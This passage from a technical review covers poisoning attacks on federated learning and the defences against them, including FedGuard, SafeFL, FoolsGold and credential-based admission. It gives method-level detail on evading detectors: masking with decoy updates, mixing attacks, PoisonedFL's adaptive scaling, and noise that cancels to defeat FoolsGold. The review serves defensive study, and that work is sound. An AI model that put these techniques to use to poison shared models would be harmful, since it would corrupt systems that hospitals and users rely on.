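An attacker who controls several clients can have each one carry out a different attack in the same round. Researchers have usually designed and tested defences against one kind of attack at a time, so a given defence may miss some of the attacks in a mixture. But if the number of hostile clients stays the same, mixing leaves fewer clients for each attack and so weakens it. Mixing therefore helps the attacker only if it impairs the defence more than it weakens the individual attacks.

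### How a loud attack can hide a quiet one

Any detector depends on an assumption about what hostile updates look like, even if its designers don't state one. For example, defences that check the length of updates work only if attackers change the length, as Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They also tested Divide and Conquer, which discards the updates that stand out most along the main direction of variation. It coped fairly well with three untargeted attacks on clothing images but remained vulnerable to backdoors.

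A mixture of attacks can also distort the statistics that the detector uses. Suppose the server discards any update more than two standard deviations from the mean. Eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and a hostile client sends 3. The mean is 1.22 and the standard deviation is 0.65, so the hostile update is 2.7 standard deviations from the mean and the server discards it. If a second hostile client sends −20, the mean drops to −0.9 and the standard deviation rises to 6.4. The server still discards the −20, but it accepts the 3, which is now only 0.6 standard deviations from the mean.

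Statisticians call this *masking*. In this example, the server can fix it by repeating the test after each removal, because the 3 stands out again once the −20 is gone. Repeating the test does not help if the less conspicuous update is normal in the property the server measures but harmful in some other way.

Attackers can also create such distractions on purpose. Yue and colleagues describe groups of hostile clients that send decoy models to mislead the server while other hostile clients continue their attack. 3DFed, a backdoor attack in their tests, uses decoys to defeat defences that reduce updates to a few dimensions before comparing them.

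Yue and colleagues split the hostile clients evenly between two attacks, in tests with 30 clients and non-IID data. One defence they tested was FreqFed, which treats each update as a signal, keeps its low-frequency components, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. FreqFed resisted each attack on its own: Neurotoxin, the backdoor attack that uses rarely changed parameters, and inner product manipulation, in which hostile clients send a multiple of the average honest update with the sign reversed. When half of the hostile clients used each attack, the grouping step failed and the defence performed much worse. Sending the same poisoned update from every hostile client may therefore be a poor strategy against defences that group updates.

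The same experiments include a counterexample. A defence called Balance accepts updates that are close to one the server computes from its own small dataset. Under this defence, Neurotoxin alone reduced accuracy by more than 40 percentage points when 20% to 50% of clients were hostile. When it was paired with either of two untargeted attacks, the loss stayed below 40 points. This result would be expected if the second attack did not interfere with the defence and only reduced the number of clients running Neurotoxin. Yue and colleagues present the mixtures as a proof of concept and report only two pairings in detail.

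### The misclassification cascade

The two attacks in a mixture may also help each other over several rounds. *FedGuard*, the August 2025 paper whose defence faced seven attacks at once, describes a cascade that starts with "Lie" attacks, which are named after A Little Is Enough and stay close to normal updates. The server repeatedly accepts them, and the global model deteriorates. Honest clients then train from the damaged model, so their updates are abnormally far from what the server expects. This makes it easier for updates from a second attack, designed to get past Krum, to be selected instead.

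Suppose a server discards updates longer than 2, and honest updates normally have a length of about 1. Hostile updates of length 1.5 pass the check and, over several rounds, pull the model away from what the honest data support. The honest clients now have large errors to correct, so they send updates of length 3, which the server discards. When a second group of hostile clients sends updates of length 0.5, there are few honest updates left to offset them. A rule such as Krum, which selects an update that lies close to others, can fail similarly if the honest updates spread out while the hostile ones stay close together.

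The mechanism is plausible, but the paper asserts it in the introduction and does not measure it separately. A proper test would run each attack alone with the same total number of hostile clients, then run the mixture and record the order in which the server accepted hostile updates. If the second attack succeeded only after the first had damaged the model, that would be good evidence of a cascade.

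### How FedGuard works

FedGuard tests how a client's model behaves on a small batch of examples that every client has to include in its training, rather than examining the update for signs of a particular attack. The idea comes from *membership inference*, a privacy attack that uses a model's confidence to work out whether a record was in its training data. The server knows that an honest client trained on the batch, so if a client's model is not confident about those examples, something has probably interfered with its training.

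To prepare the test, the server collects a few clean examples before any client takes part and copies them many times to form a public batch. The repetition makes an honest model fit these examples very closely, so tampering causes a larger drop in confidence.

It then trains 100 *shadow models* on the batch. Some imitate honest clients, while others imitate clients that carry out known attacks. The server picks one of the honest shadow models at random as a reference and compares all the others with it. Let $p_i$ be the list of probabilities that a model assigns to the $L$ possible classes for example $i$, and $r_i$ the reference model's list. The first feature is the mean squared error between the two over all $N$ examples:

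$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - r_i \rVert^2.$$

The second is the true-class confidence difference, which looks only at the probability of the correct class $l_i$:

$$\text{TCD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl| p_i[l_i] - r_i[l_i] \bigr|.$$

For example, suppose the reference model gives the correct digit in an image a probability of 0.98 and one other digit the remaining 0.02. An honest client's model gives the two digits 0.95 and 0.05, and a poisoned one gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The true-class difference is 0.03 for the honest model and 0.58 for the poisoned one, and the squared errors are about 0.0002 and 0.07.

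The shadow models are already labeled hostile or honest, so the server can use their two features to train a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. When real training starts, the server sends each client a copy of the batch of clean examples, and the client trains on it together with its own data. In every round, the server runs the batch through each client's model, computes the two features and averages only the models that the classifier labels honest. If the classifier rejects every model, the server keeps the one with the lowest MSE.

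### Seven attackers and one honest client

The most detailed test in *FedGuard* had eight clients, seven of them hostile, and lasted ten rounds. The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. Each hostile client used a different attack:

- The label-flipping and backdoor clients altered half of their local data.
- Three others reversed the sign of their update, replaced their parameters with random values, or flipped a bit in each parameter's binary representation.
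- The Lie client added Gaussian noise to its parameters, and the Krum client halved them. Both are simpler than the published attacks from which they take their names.

FedGuard was compared with rules including the median and FLTrust. *Bulyan* uses Krum to select updates and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. *Loss function-based rejection* (LFR) tests each update on clean validation data and keeps those that reduce the error most. The table gives the number of rounds, out of ten, in which each rule accepted each attack.

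| Attack | FedGuard | FLTrust | LFR | Bulyan | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Sign flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Random parameters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bit flip | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Lie | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Krum | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Final accuracy of the model | 84.82% | 57.87% | 9.53% | 9.53% | 9.53% |

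An accuracy of 9.53% is no better than guessing among ten digits. FLTrust stopped most of the obvious attacks but accepted the Lie and Krum attacks in every round. An altered update still receives a positive trust score if the attack preserves its general direction.

The Bulyan column is the closest the paper comes to evidence for the cascade. With seven hostile clients out of eight, the paper's version of Bulyan keeps one update per round. Over ten rounds, the server chose nine Lie updates and one Krum update, and never the honest client's. This is consistent with a Krum attack that succeeded because of earlier damage. But the nine Lie updates alone could probably have ruined the model, and the paper does not report the round in which the server accepted the Krum update.

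The number of mistakes does not reliably indicate the damage. Like Bulyan, LFR keeps one update per round in this setting, and it ended with the same accuracy even though it chose the honest client in five of ten rounds. FLTrust accepted 30 hostile updates and did much better. A server that adopts a single update lets one hostile client determine the whole change to the model, whereas FLTrust's weighted average reduces each client's influence. The tens in the median's column do not indicate a detection failure, because the median uses every client's update by design.

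### How much the FedGuard test proves

The median and Bulyan, two of the competing rules, rely on an honest majority, which this test lacks because seven of the eight clients are hostile. The failure of these rules shows that they are unsuitable for such a federation, but not that mixing attacks caused it. Seven clients using the same attack might have made them fail just as easily.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but the test disadvantages it in another way, by giving it very little clean data. The clean dataset contained 0.01% of MNIST's 70,000 images, or about seven images for ten digits, whereas FLTrust's designers used about 100 examples. The paper gives the competing rules that rely on clean data the same amount, so the test is a fair comparison of how these methods work with almost no clean data. It provides little evidence of how FLTrust would handle the mixture of attacks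 under its intended conditions.

FedGuard's weak point is its classifier, which learns from attacks that the server simulates. All seven attacks in the test are well-known types that a server could include among its shadow models, and the paper does not test a type that the simulation left out. It also does not test an attacker who adapts to the defence, although every hostile client receives the clean examples. Such an attacker could train the model to be confident on those examples and adjust the rest of the model to carry a backdoor.

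The final accuracy of 85% is also difficult to explain. FedGuard accepted no hostile client, so the global model learned only from the one honest client and the seven public images. The paper uses a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01 to split the data, which puts nearly all images of a given digit on one client. With eight clients, each would typically hold one or two digits, and a model that has seen so few digits should not reach that accuracy. The honest client may by chance have held most of the digits, or the split may have been more even than the parameter suggests.

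The other rules rank differently in the larger tests, which ran for 30 rounds with 30 clients, 27 of them hostile, and included all seven attacks. On MNIST with non-IID data, FedGuard reached 92.9%, the median 64.0%, FLTrust 27.4%, and Bulyan and LFR both 9.6%. On traffic signs, LFR reached 86.7%, close to FedGuard's 87.3%, while the other three stayed below 1%.

The median's 64% is surprising because the rule needs an honest majority. The variety of attacks may explain it. The random parameters scatter on both sides of zero, and clients that poison only half their data still learn something useful, so the middle value can stay close to the honest one. Twenty-seven clients all pushing in the same direction would pull it away. Mixing attacks can therefore make a large hostile majority less effective.

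FedGuard performed best in all of these tests, and with no hostile clients it converged about as well as federated averaging. The results are good evidence for testing a model's behaviour instead of the shape of its update, but weaker evidence for the claim that FedGuard can handle any mixture of attacks.

### Building test data from past models

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, a defence for servers that have no clean data. SafeFL also judges clients' models by their behaviour, but it generates the test examples itself.

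In the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages the largest group and stores each resulting global model. It then looks for a set of artificial examples that would reproduce the path training has taken. It picks a stored model $w_\alpha$ and the one that came 15 rounds later. Starting from $w_\alpha$, it trains for 15 steps on the artificial examples, which gives a model $\hat{w}$, and adjusts the examples' features $X$ and labels $Y$ to reduce the distance to the real later model:

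$$\min_{X,Y}\ \lVert \hat{w}(X, Y, w_\alpha) - w_{\alpha+15} \rVert^2.$$

The server repeats this thousands of times with different starting points and ends up with 100 artificial examples. Hostile models must make larger errors on these examples than honest ones do, but the examples need not resemble any client's data. From then on, the server measures every client's error on them in each round. One variant, SafeFL-ML, discards clients whose error is above the median and gives more weight to those with lower errors. The other, SafeFL-CL, groups clients by error and keeps the largest group.

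Both variants need an honest majority at the start. If hostile clients formed the largest group in the early rounds, the server would store poisoned models and build its test examples from them. SafeFL and FedGuard therefore suit different situations. FedGuard needs a few clean examples but is reported to work with 90% of clients hostile. SafeFL needs no clean examples, and Dou and colleagues tested it with up to 40% of clients hostile.

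### What mixing did to existing detectors

The SafeFL experiments are more useful than FedGuard's for judging mixtures because they also test each component attack alone, with the same share of hostile clients. In the main tests, 30% of clients were hostile and every client took part in every round. The component attacks were *Scaling*, which enlarges a backdoored update; *DBA*, which splits a trigger between clients; and *Trim*, an untargeted attack designed against the trimmed mean. In the mixtures, different hostile clients used different attacks.

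The table shows detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the share of clients the server classified correctly) for SafeFL-CL and five of the seven existing detectors in the comparison. FLDetector predicts each client's next model from earlier ones and flags clients whose models repeatedly differ from the prediction. FLAME groups updates, then clips them and adds noise. DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator check clients' models for signs of backdoors.

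| Detector | Scaling | DBA | Scaling + DBA | Trim | Trim + DBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| FLAME | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FLTrust | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DeepSight | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SafeFL-CL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

FLDetector gives the clearest example of a harmful mixture. It classified every client correctly under Scaling and 89% under DBA, but only 69% when the two attacks were mixed. With the mixture, it missed about 34% of the hostile clients and excluded about 30% of the honest ones. (The paper's headings for these two error rates appear to be swapped, since the accuracies add up only if the headings are reversed.) The final model's accuracy was 0.54 under the mixture, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 under the separate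 attacks.

FLAME did better against Scaling and DBA together than against either alone. It missed no hostile clients under the mixture, compared with 7% under each separate attack, and excluded fewer honest ones. Of the seven existing detectors, only FLDetector and DeepSight did worse against this mixture than against either attack alone, and DeepSight's drop was just 0.02. Combining Trim and DBA hurt DeepSight much more, lowering its accuracy from 0.88 to 0.75, while FLTrust improved.

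Even FLDetector's weakness depended on the dataset. On MNIST, its accuracy fell to 0.70 under Scaling and DBA together, from 0.94 and 0.90 under the separate attacks. On the three other datasets, it never fell by more than 0.04. An attacker who knows which detector the server runs may be able to find a mixture that defeats it, but mixing attacks at random may be as likely to help detection as to hinder it.

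SafeFL-CL was the most consistent method in the comparison, with an accuracy of at least 0.96 under both mixtures on all five datasets. Its accuracy depended on the number of artificial examples, rising from 0.72 with 10 examples to 0.98 with 150 under Trim and DBA. It also stayed accurate under an adaptive attack, at 0.95 on CIFAR-10.

The figures for SafeFL-ML do not match its description. It cuts at the median, so it excludes about half the clients in every round, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. If all 100 clients are honest, detection accuracy should be around 0.50, but the paper reports 0.94. With 30 hostile clients, the server would have to exclude 20 honest ones as well, so the best possible accuracy is 0.80, but the reported values for the five attacks in the table are 0.90 to 0.95. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are also identical for the two mixtures under most of the detectors,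 which suggests a copying error. These problems do not directly affect the results for FLDetector and FLAME, but they are a reason to replicate the experiments.

### When the attackers' goals conflict

A mixture can also fail because its parts work against each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, who use game theory to adapt a defence to mixed attacks, write down the joint aim of a set $B$ of clients that plant a backdoor and a set $U$ of clients that want to ruin the model. Together they try to minimise

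$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} f(w, D'_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} f(w, D_i),$$

where $f$ is the model's average error on a dataset, $D_i$ is a client's genuine data and $D'_i$ is a copy in which the attacker has altered some of the examples. The unaltered examples in $D'_i$ reward a model that works well, while the second term rewards one that works badly. A backdoor also loses its value if the model becomes so inaccurate that nobody deploys it.

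Dou and colleagues' results for ordinary robust aggregation show this conflict. They compared DBA alone with DBA mixed with the untargeted Trim attack, using the median, the trimmed mean and Krum on five datasets. The mixture reduced the backdoor's success in 13 of the 15 comparisons and never increased it. On CIFAR-10 with the median, the backdoor succeeded 14% of the time in the mixture and 24% alone, while the model's overall accuracy was only 22%. Part of the reduction must come from having fewer clients to plant the backdoor, since the total number of hostile clients did not change.

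Two backdoors with different triggers and different target labels can also obstruct each other. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared one attacker with eight independent ones. Every attacker took part in every round and sent unscaled updates. The comparison shows what a coordinated attacker would have to overcome, although independent attackers do not carry out a combined attack in the sense used here.

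| Dataset | Average backdoor success, one attacker | Average backdoor success, eight attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% |

On the first three datasets, the attackers interfered with each other but did more harm in total, because most of the eight backdoors worked. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, all eight failed. The experiment's design probably exaggerated the interference, because all eight triggers were 24-pixel rectangles in the same corner of the image. The 4 × 6 and 6 × 4 triggers, for example, shared 16 pixels but had different target labels.

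Nguyen and colleagues also had the eight attackers take turns, ten rounds apart, each sending one update scaled by 100. Every backdoor worked almost perfectly at first but had nearly vanished by the next attack. A single backdoor planted this way also fades when there are no other attackers, so the later attacks may have sped up the loss without being its only cause.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, found an even sharper conflict among three independent attackers on CIFAR-10. Across four earlier attack methods, the average success rate ranged from 31% to 53%, and the best attacker's rate was 80 to 93 percentage points higher than the worst's. In most cases, one attacker succeeded almost completely and the others had very little success.

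Their explanation is that a typical backdoor gives images with the trigger an internal representation unlike that of any genuine class. Separate attackers tend to produce similar representations and rely on many of the same neurons, but they need those neurons to lead to different labels. Neurotoxin can make this overlap more likely, since every attacker who uses it looks for the parameters that honest clients change least.

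If this explanation is right, attackers can avoid the conflict by making the network represent images with the trigger like genuine images of the target class. The paper's new attack, Mirage, does this by training a small detector to distinguish the two and then adjusting the trigger until the detector fails. Each target class already has its own place in the model, so the attackers no longer compete and do not need to know about each other. With three attackers, average success was 99.5% and the gap between attackers was 0.3 points. Against Multi-Krum, average success was still 92.3%. An earlier attack with an optimised trigger, A3FL, also avoided the conflict when there was no defence, but under Multi-Krum its average success fell to 78% and the gap grew to 64 points.

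Backdoors from different clients can interfere with each other even when one attacker coordinates them. *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024) studied a single attacker who assigns a different trigger and target label to each of several compromised clients. In a preliminary test with three such clients on traffic signs, an existing backdoor often weakened sharply when a new one took hold, even though the triggers were in different corners of the image. The clients still train separately and send updates that change the model in different directions.

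But a coordinated attacker can plan around this. Liu and colleagues adjust the hostile clients' training to make their updates more alike, and design triggers that the model can easily tell apart. All the backdoors then succeeded more than 80% of the time, while some planted with earlier methods had success rates below 50% or close to zero.

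## Fake clients working with compromised clients

An attacker can create many fake clients cheaply but, without genuine data, learns little from them about what honest updates look like. With a compromised client, the attacker can train on real data to see what an honest client would send, but must first take over someone else's device and stay undetected, or pay for access to one that is already hijacked. Mozaffari and colleagues describe a hybrid adversary that uses the data on a few compromised clients and adds many fake clients to increase the number it controls.

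### What fake clients can do alone

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, introduced a model poisoning attack that needs only fake clients. The attacker knows nothing except the global model that the server sends out. They pick a useless model $w'$ with the same structure, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

$$u_a = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number, by default a million. The fake clients therefore pull the global model towards the same bad model in every round.

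In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, adding ten fake ones reduced the accuracy of federated averaging to that of random guessing. Against the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients cut accuracy by 32% on a dataset of shopping records. Two simpler attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the last change to the global model, cut it by at most 4%.

The server in these tests knew how many fake clients there were and trimmed that many values from each end. This removes the fake values, but it also removes honest values from the opposite end. The nine scattered honest updates used earlier (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4) have a trimmed mean of 1 whether the server trims one, two or three values from each end. If one fake client sends −1,000,000 and the server trims one value from each end, the mean falls to 0.63. With two fake clients and two values trimmed from each end it is 0.29, and with three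 it is 0. Clipping the updates first did not solve the problem. On clothing images, accuracy under attack was at most 68% at any clipping limit, compared with 85% without an attack.

MPAF's fake updates also partly cancel each other out from round to round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that over 35% of the values in an MPAF update changed sign from one round to the next. The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random direction (up or down) for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training. To make the fake updates look plausible, the attacker copies the relative sizes of honest changes, which it estimates from successive global models.

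In PoisonedFL, the attacker also checks whether the attack is working by counting how many parameters have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server were filtering out the fake updates, about half the parameters would match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches is enough to rule out chance at the 1% level. If there are fewer, the attacker shrinks the updates by 30% and tries again. This lets the attacker adapt to a defence without knowing what it is.

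With 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points across five datasets, eight defences and plain averaging. In most cases with a defence, it did more damage than earlier attacks with access to every honest update.

### How the hybrid attack works

The hybrid attacker's generator is a *denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (DDPM) trained on the compromised clients' data. It learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. The attacker generates five images per class for each fake client and distributes them unevenly, so that the fake clients' data differ from one another much as honest clients' data do.

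In each round, the attacker trains the current global model on the synthetic data of 25 randomly chosen fake clients. The resulting updates stand in for the honest updates that the attacker cannot see. The poisoned update starts from their average, $\bar{u}$, and moves away from it in a harmful direction $\omega$:

$$u_a = \bar{u} + \gamma\,\omega.$$

An existing method, DYN-OPT, chooses $\gamma$ to suit the server's merging rule. Against the median and the trimmed mean, it maximises the distance between $\bar{u}$ and the merged result. Against Multi-Krum, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the rule still selects the hostile updates. Against clipping, it scales the update down to the limit. Every hostile client the server selects, fake or compromised, then sends the poisoned update.

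### Hybrid attackers compared with the other two

Mozaffari and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, with the images divided among 1,000 clients, and on FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,400 writers. The server selected 25 clients per round. All three types of attacker controlled the same share of clients, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 10% of clients are hostile.

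| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Clipping ($\tau = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 76.1% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| 0 | 112 | 49.0% | 43.9% | 82.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 110 | 33.5% | 29.4% | 48.2% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 108 | 34.4% | 28.6% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 106 | 33.5% | 27.9% | 35.7% | 44.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 33.1% | 27.3% | 34.2% | 41.7% |

Five compromised clients with 106 fake ones did almost as much damage as 100 compromised clients, and at the paper's assumed prices they would cost $500 instead of $10,000. A single compromised client was nearly enough against the median and the trimmed mean. The synthetic images evidently do not have to be very good, since that client had no images of cats, frogs or trucks and only one of an airplane, which the generator reproduced with added noise.

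The hybrid attack was less effective on FEMNIST. With 10% of clients hostile, it reduced accuracy by only 5 to 8 points. With 30% hostile, it did much more damage than fake clients alone but clearly less than compromised clients alone:

| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 84.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0 | 1,458 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 85.6% |
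| 4 | 1,452 | 62.5% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| 17 | 1,433 | 56.3% | 54.2% | 61.9% |
| 1,020 | 0 | 52.3% | 40.4% | 47.8% |

One possible reason is that each FEMNIST client holds one person's handwriting, so data from 17 writers capture little of the variety among 3,400.

These figures may understate the damage because they give the model's highest accuracy in any round. On CIFAR-10 with clipping, honest updates shrank below the clipping limit as the model converged, while fake ones stayed at it. The fake clients therefore gained influence after about round 1,500 of 2,000, when the model may already have passed its peak accuracy.

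### How much the genuine data help

The fake-only attacker in these tables used MPAF, while the others used DYN-OPT, so the comparison changes both the data and the attack method. In the longer version of their paper, Mozaffari and colleagues tested the effect of the data alone. They kept the five compromised and 106 fake clients but gave the fake ones copies of the stolen images instead of synthetic images. Against Multi-Krum, the attack reduced accuracy by 6.5 points with the copies, compared with 47.8 points with synthetic images from the diffusion model. Synthetic images from DCGAN, an older type of generator, were almost as effective, reducing accuracy by 43.5 points.

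With copied images, the attack did less damage than MPAF against every rule except Multi-Krum. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copied data produce updates that are too similar. The attacker then probably underestimates how much honest updates vary, and so how far a poisoned update can differ from them without standing out. Synthetic data give a better estimate of that variation.

An attacker may not need genuine data at all. PoisonedFL used none, yet it raised the error rate by at least 16 points in every test, including those with Multi-Krum. MPAF reduced accuracy under Multi-Krum by only 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, even with 20% of clients hostile. The two papers used different models and settings, but some of the hybrid attack's apparent advantage may come from comparing it with a weak fake-only attack. Running PoisonedFL and the hybrid attack in the same federation would be a better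 test. Mozaffari and colleagues also note that an attacker with representative public data would not have to compromise any clients. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise gives fake clients artificial data, and criticises earlier attacks for relying on shared client data, which is resource-intensive and impractical in privacy-sensitive systems.

### Giving less weight to similar clients

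Fake clients that serve one attacker share a goal, so their updates may resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, based a defence called *FoolsGold* on this assumption. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds to get a history $H_i$, and measures the similarity of every pair of histories by the cosine of the angle between them, $c_{ij}$. Each client's weight depends on its closest match:

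$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} c_{ij}.$$

Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.98 to each other. Two honest clients have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and 0.3 to the fake ones. To avoid penalising honest clients just for resembling fake ones, FoolsGold first reduces their similarity to the fake clients from 0.3 to 0.09. It then gives the honest clients a weight of 0.8 and the fake ones 0.02. Finally, it divides all weights by the largest and applies a function that pushes them towards 0 or 1, so the honest clients get a weight of 1 and the fake ones 0.

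FoolsGold does not need an honest majority. In a test with ten honest clients that each held one digit, two fake clients caused a model trained with plain averaging to misclassify 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold blocked the attack even with 990 fake clients. It does little against a single attacker because it works by detecting clients with similar updates, but adding Multi-Krum stopped a lone attacker and five fake clients at the same time. The server must also see each client's updates, which secure aggregation prevents. If most phones take part only once, the server has little history to compare.

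Varied data alone may not defeat FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues gave five fake clients different mixtures of data, and the attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time because all five were training the model toward the same wrong label. The hybrid attack as Mozaffari and colleagues describe it should be even easier to detect, since the hostile clients send the same update, but the researchers did not test it against FoolsGold. The hybrid attack's synthetic data mainly help against rules such as Multi-Krum, which look for updates far from the rest.

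The attacker has to vary the updates themselves to get past FoolsGold. Two fake clients can send $a + \zeta$ and $a - \zeta$, where $a$ is the poisoned update and $\zeta$ is random noise. The two updates look different, but the noise cancels when the server adds them. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that most affect the model's predictions. An attacker can also hold back poisoned updates whenever the fake clients' histories become too similar, but may then need at least ten fake clients for each honest client whose data counteract the attack.

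Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, show how badly FoolsGold can fail. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When fake clients sent identical random updates, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.89 even with 15 of them. When five fake clients each added strong independent noise, the AUC fell to 0.46. The hospitals' updates were now more alike than the fake clients' updates, so FoolsGold gradually shifted all the weight to the fake clients. The attack failed with weaker noise, and this version of FoolsGold lacked the option to compare only important parameters.

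The same study also tested fake clients that trained on real patient records with reversed labels, a setup closer to the hybrid adversary. With ten of these clients, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all fell below chance, while FoolsGold stayed at 0.89.

*FLAegis* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. It groups clients by the similarity of their models and, if it finds more than one group, splits the clients into two sets and treats the larger as honest. If there were enough fake clients with similar models, it would therefore exclude the honest ones.

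### Limiting participation and checking devices

Cao and Gong found that selecting fewer clients per round barely helped against fake clients. MPAF remained effective against the trimmed mean whether the server selected 1% of clients or all of them, because sampling does not change the expected share of fake ones. Limiting how often each client may take part also helps little if the attacker can register more clients. The server can also limit the weight it gives to each client's declared amount of data, which is easy to inflate. All these limits assume that one participant cannot easily obtain many identities.

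*Device attestation* is meant to enforce this with hardware. A secure chip signs a statement that the client is a genuine device running approved software, which an emulated phone should be unable to produce. The server's operator has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the attacker cannot extract the chip's key. But the fake clients in Mozaffari and colleagues' cost example are real hijacked devices, such as traffic cameras, on which the attacker installs the application and loads synthetic data. These devices might pass the check. If attestation also covered the training software, the attacker could not write updates by hand, but could still poison the data. Fung and colleagues likewise note that trusted hardware in general does not secure the training data.

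### Admitting only known participants

Hospitals and banks are already licensed, so a consortium can require proof of identity. In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, an authority such as a licensing board issues each hospital a digital credential, and the server merges updates only from credentialed hospitals. The system rejected all 15,785 attempts by fake clients to submit an update during training, and the AUC was the same as without an attack. Unlike FoolsGold, this check does not depend on what the updates contain, so better synthetic data do not help the attacker. The check relies on the authority to be honest and careful and to keep its signing key safe.

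Admission control does not stop compromised clients, because they have valid credentials. When the two largest hospitals trained on reversed labels, the average AUC fell to 0.41 under plain averaging but stayed at 0.89 with the median, since two hospitals out of ten are a small minority. The two defences therefore complement each other against a hybrid adversary, because admission control removes the fake clients and robust aggregation limits the few compromised ones that remain. However, Tertulino and colleagues tested fake and compromised clients separately, and their compromised hospitals only reversed labels, which would be easier to stop than an attack using DYN-OPT.

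The system records admissions on a blockchain so that every hospital can audit them. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that if the hospitals trust one operator, ordinary digital certificates would exclude fake clients just as well and with fewer resources. A service for millions of phones has no equivalent of a licensing board, so it must rely on account checks or attestation, which a determined attacker may get around.

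## Blocking honest clients while poisoning the model

An attacker can raise the hostile share of a round's updates by blocking honest clients instead of enrolling fake ones, and checks on who may join do not stop this. Blocking also deprives the model of information. If only a few clients hold examples of a class and their updates never arrive, the model learns little about that class, even if every update that arrives is honest.

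*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of network-level attackers in federated learning. The attacker blocks updates from selected clients and may also control a few compromised clients that send poisoned updates. The attacker aims to reduce the model's accuracy on one class while leaving the others intact. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government or company that controls part of the internet might use such an attack to censor a word-prediction model, for instance in a minority language whose speakers live in one region.

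### Finding the clients that matter

The attack exploits the uneven contributions that clients make to a given class, since only some contribute much. To find these clients, the attacker collects examples of the target class and joins as an ordinary client, so it receives the global model in every round. Let $\ell(w)$ be the error of a model with parameters $w$ on the collected examples.

If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can read client $j$'s update $u_j$ and calculate how much that client's training reduced the error:

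$$L_t^j = \ell(w_t) - \ell(w_t + u_j).$$

Severi and colleagues do not expect unencrypted traffic in practice and include it as a worst case. With encryption, the attacker can still see who takes part, but not what they send. (*FLARE* (2025) describes an eavesdropper who also obtains the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets.) The attacker therefore compares successive global models,

$$L_t = \ell(w_t) - \ell(w_{t+1}),$$

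and credits the whole improvement to every client in the round. Each client's score is its average over the rounds in which it took part.

For example, suppose only client A holds the target class. The error falls by 0.3 in a round with A and B, rises by 0.1 in a round with B and C, and falls by 0.2 in a round with A and C. Averaging the reductions over each client's rounds gives scores of 0.25 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.05 for C. A has the highest score, although no single round shows which client was responsible.

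After a number of rounds, the attacker starts blocking the highest-scoring clients whenever the server selects them. It keeps updating the scores and can change which clients it blocks as training continues. The server merges whichever updates arrive.

### How long the attacker has to watch

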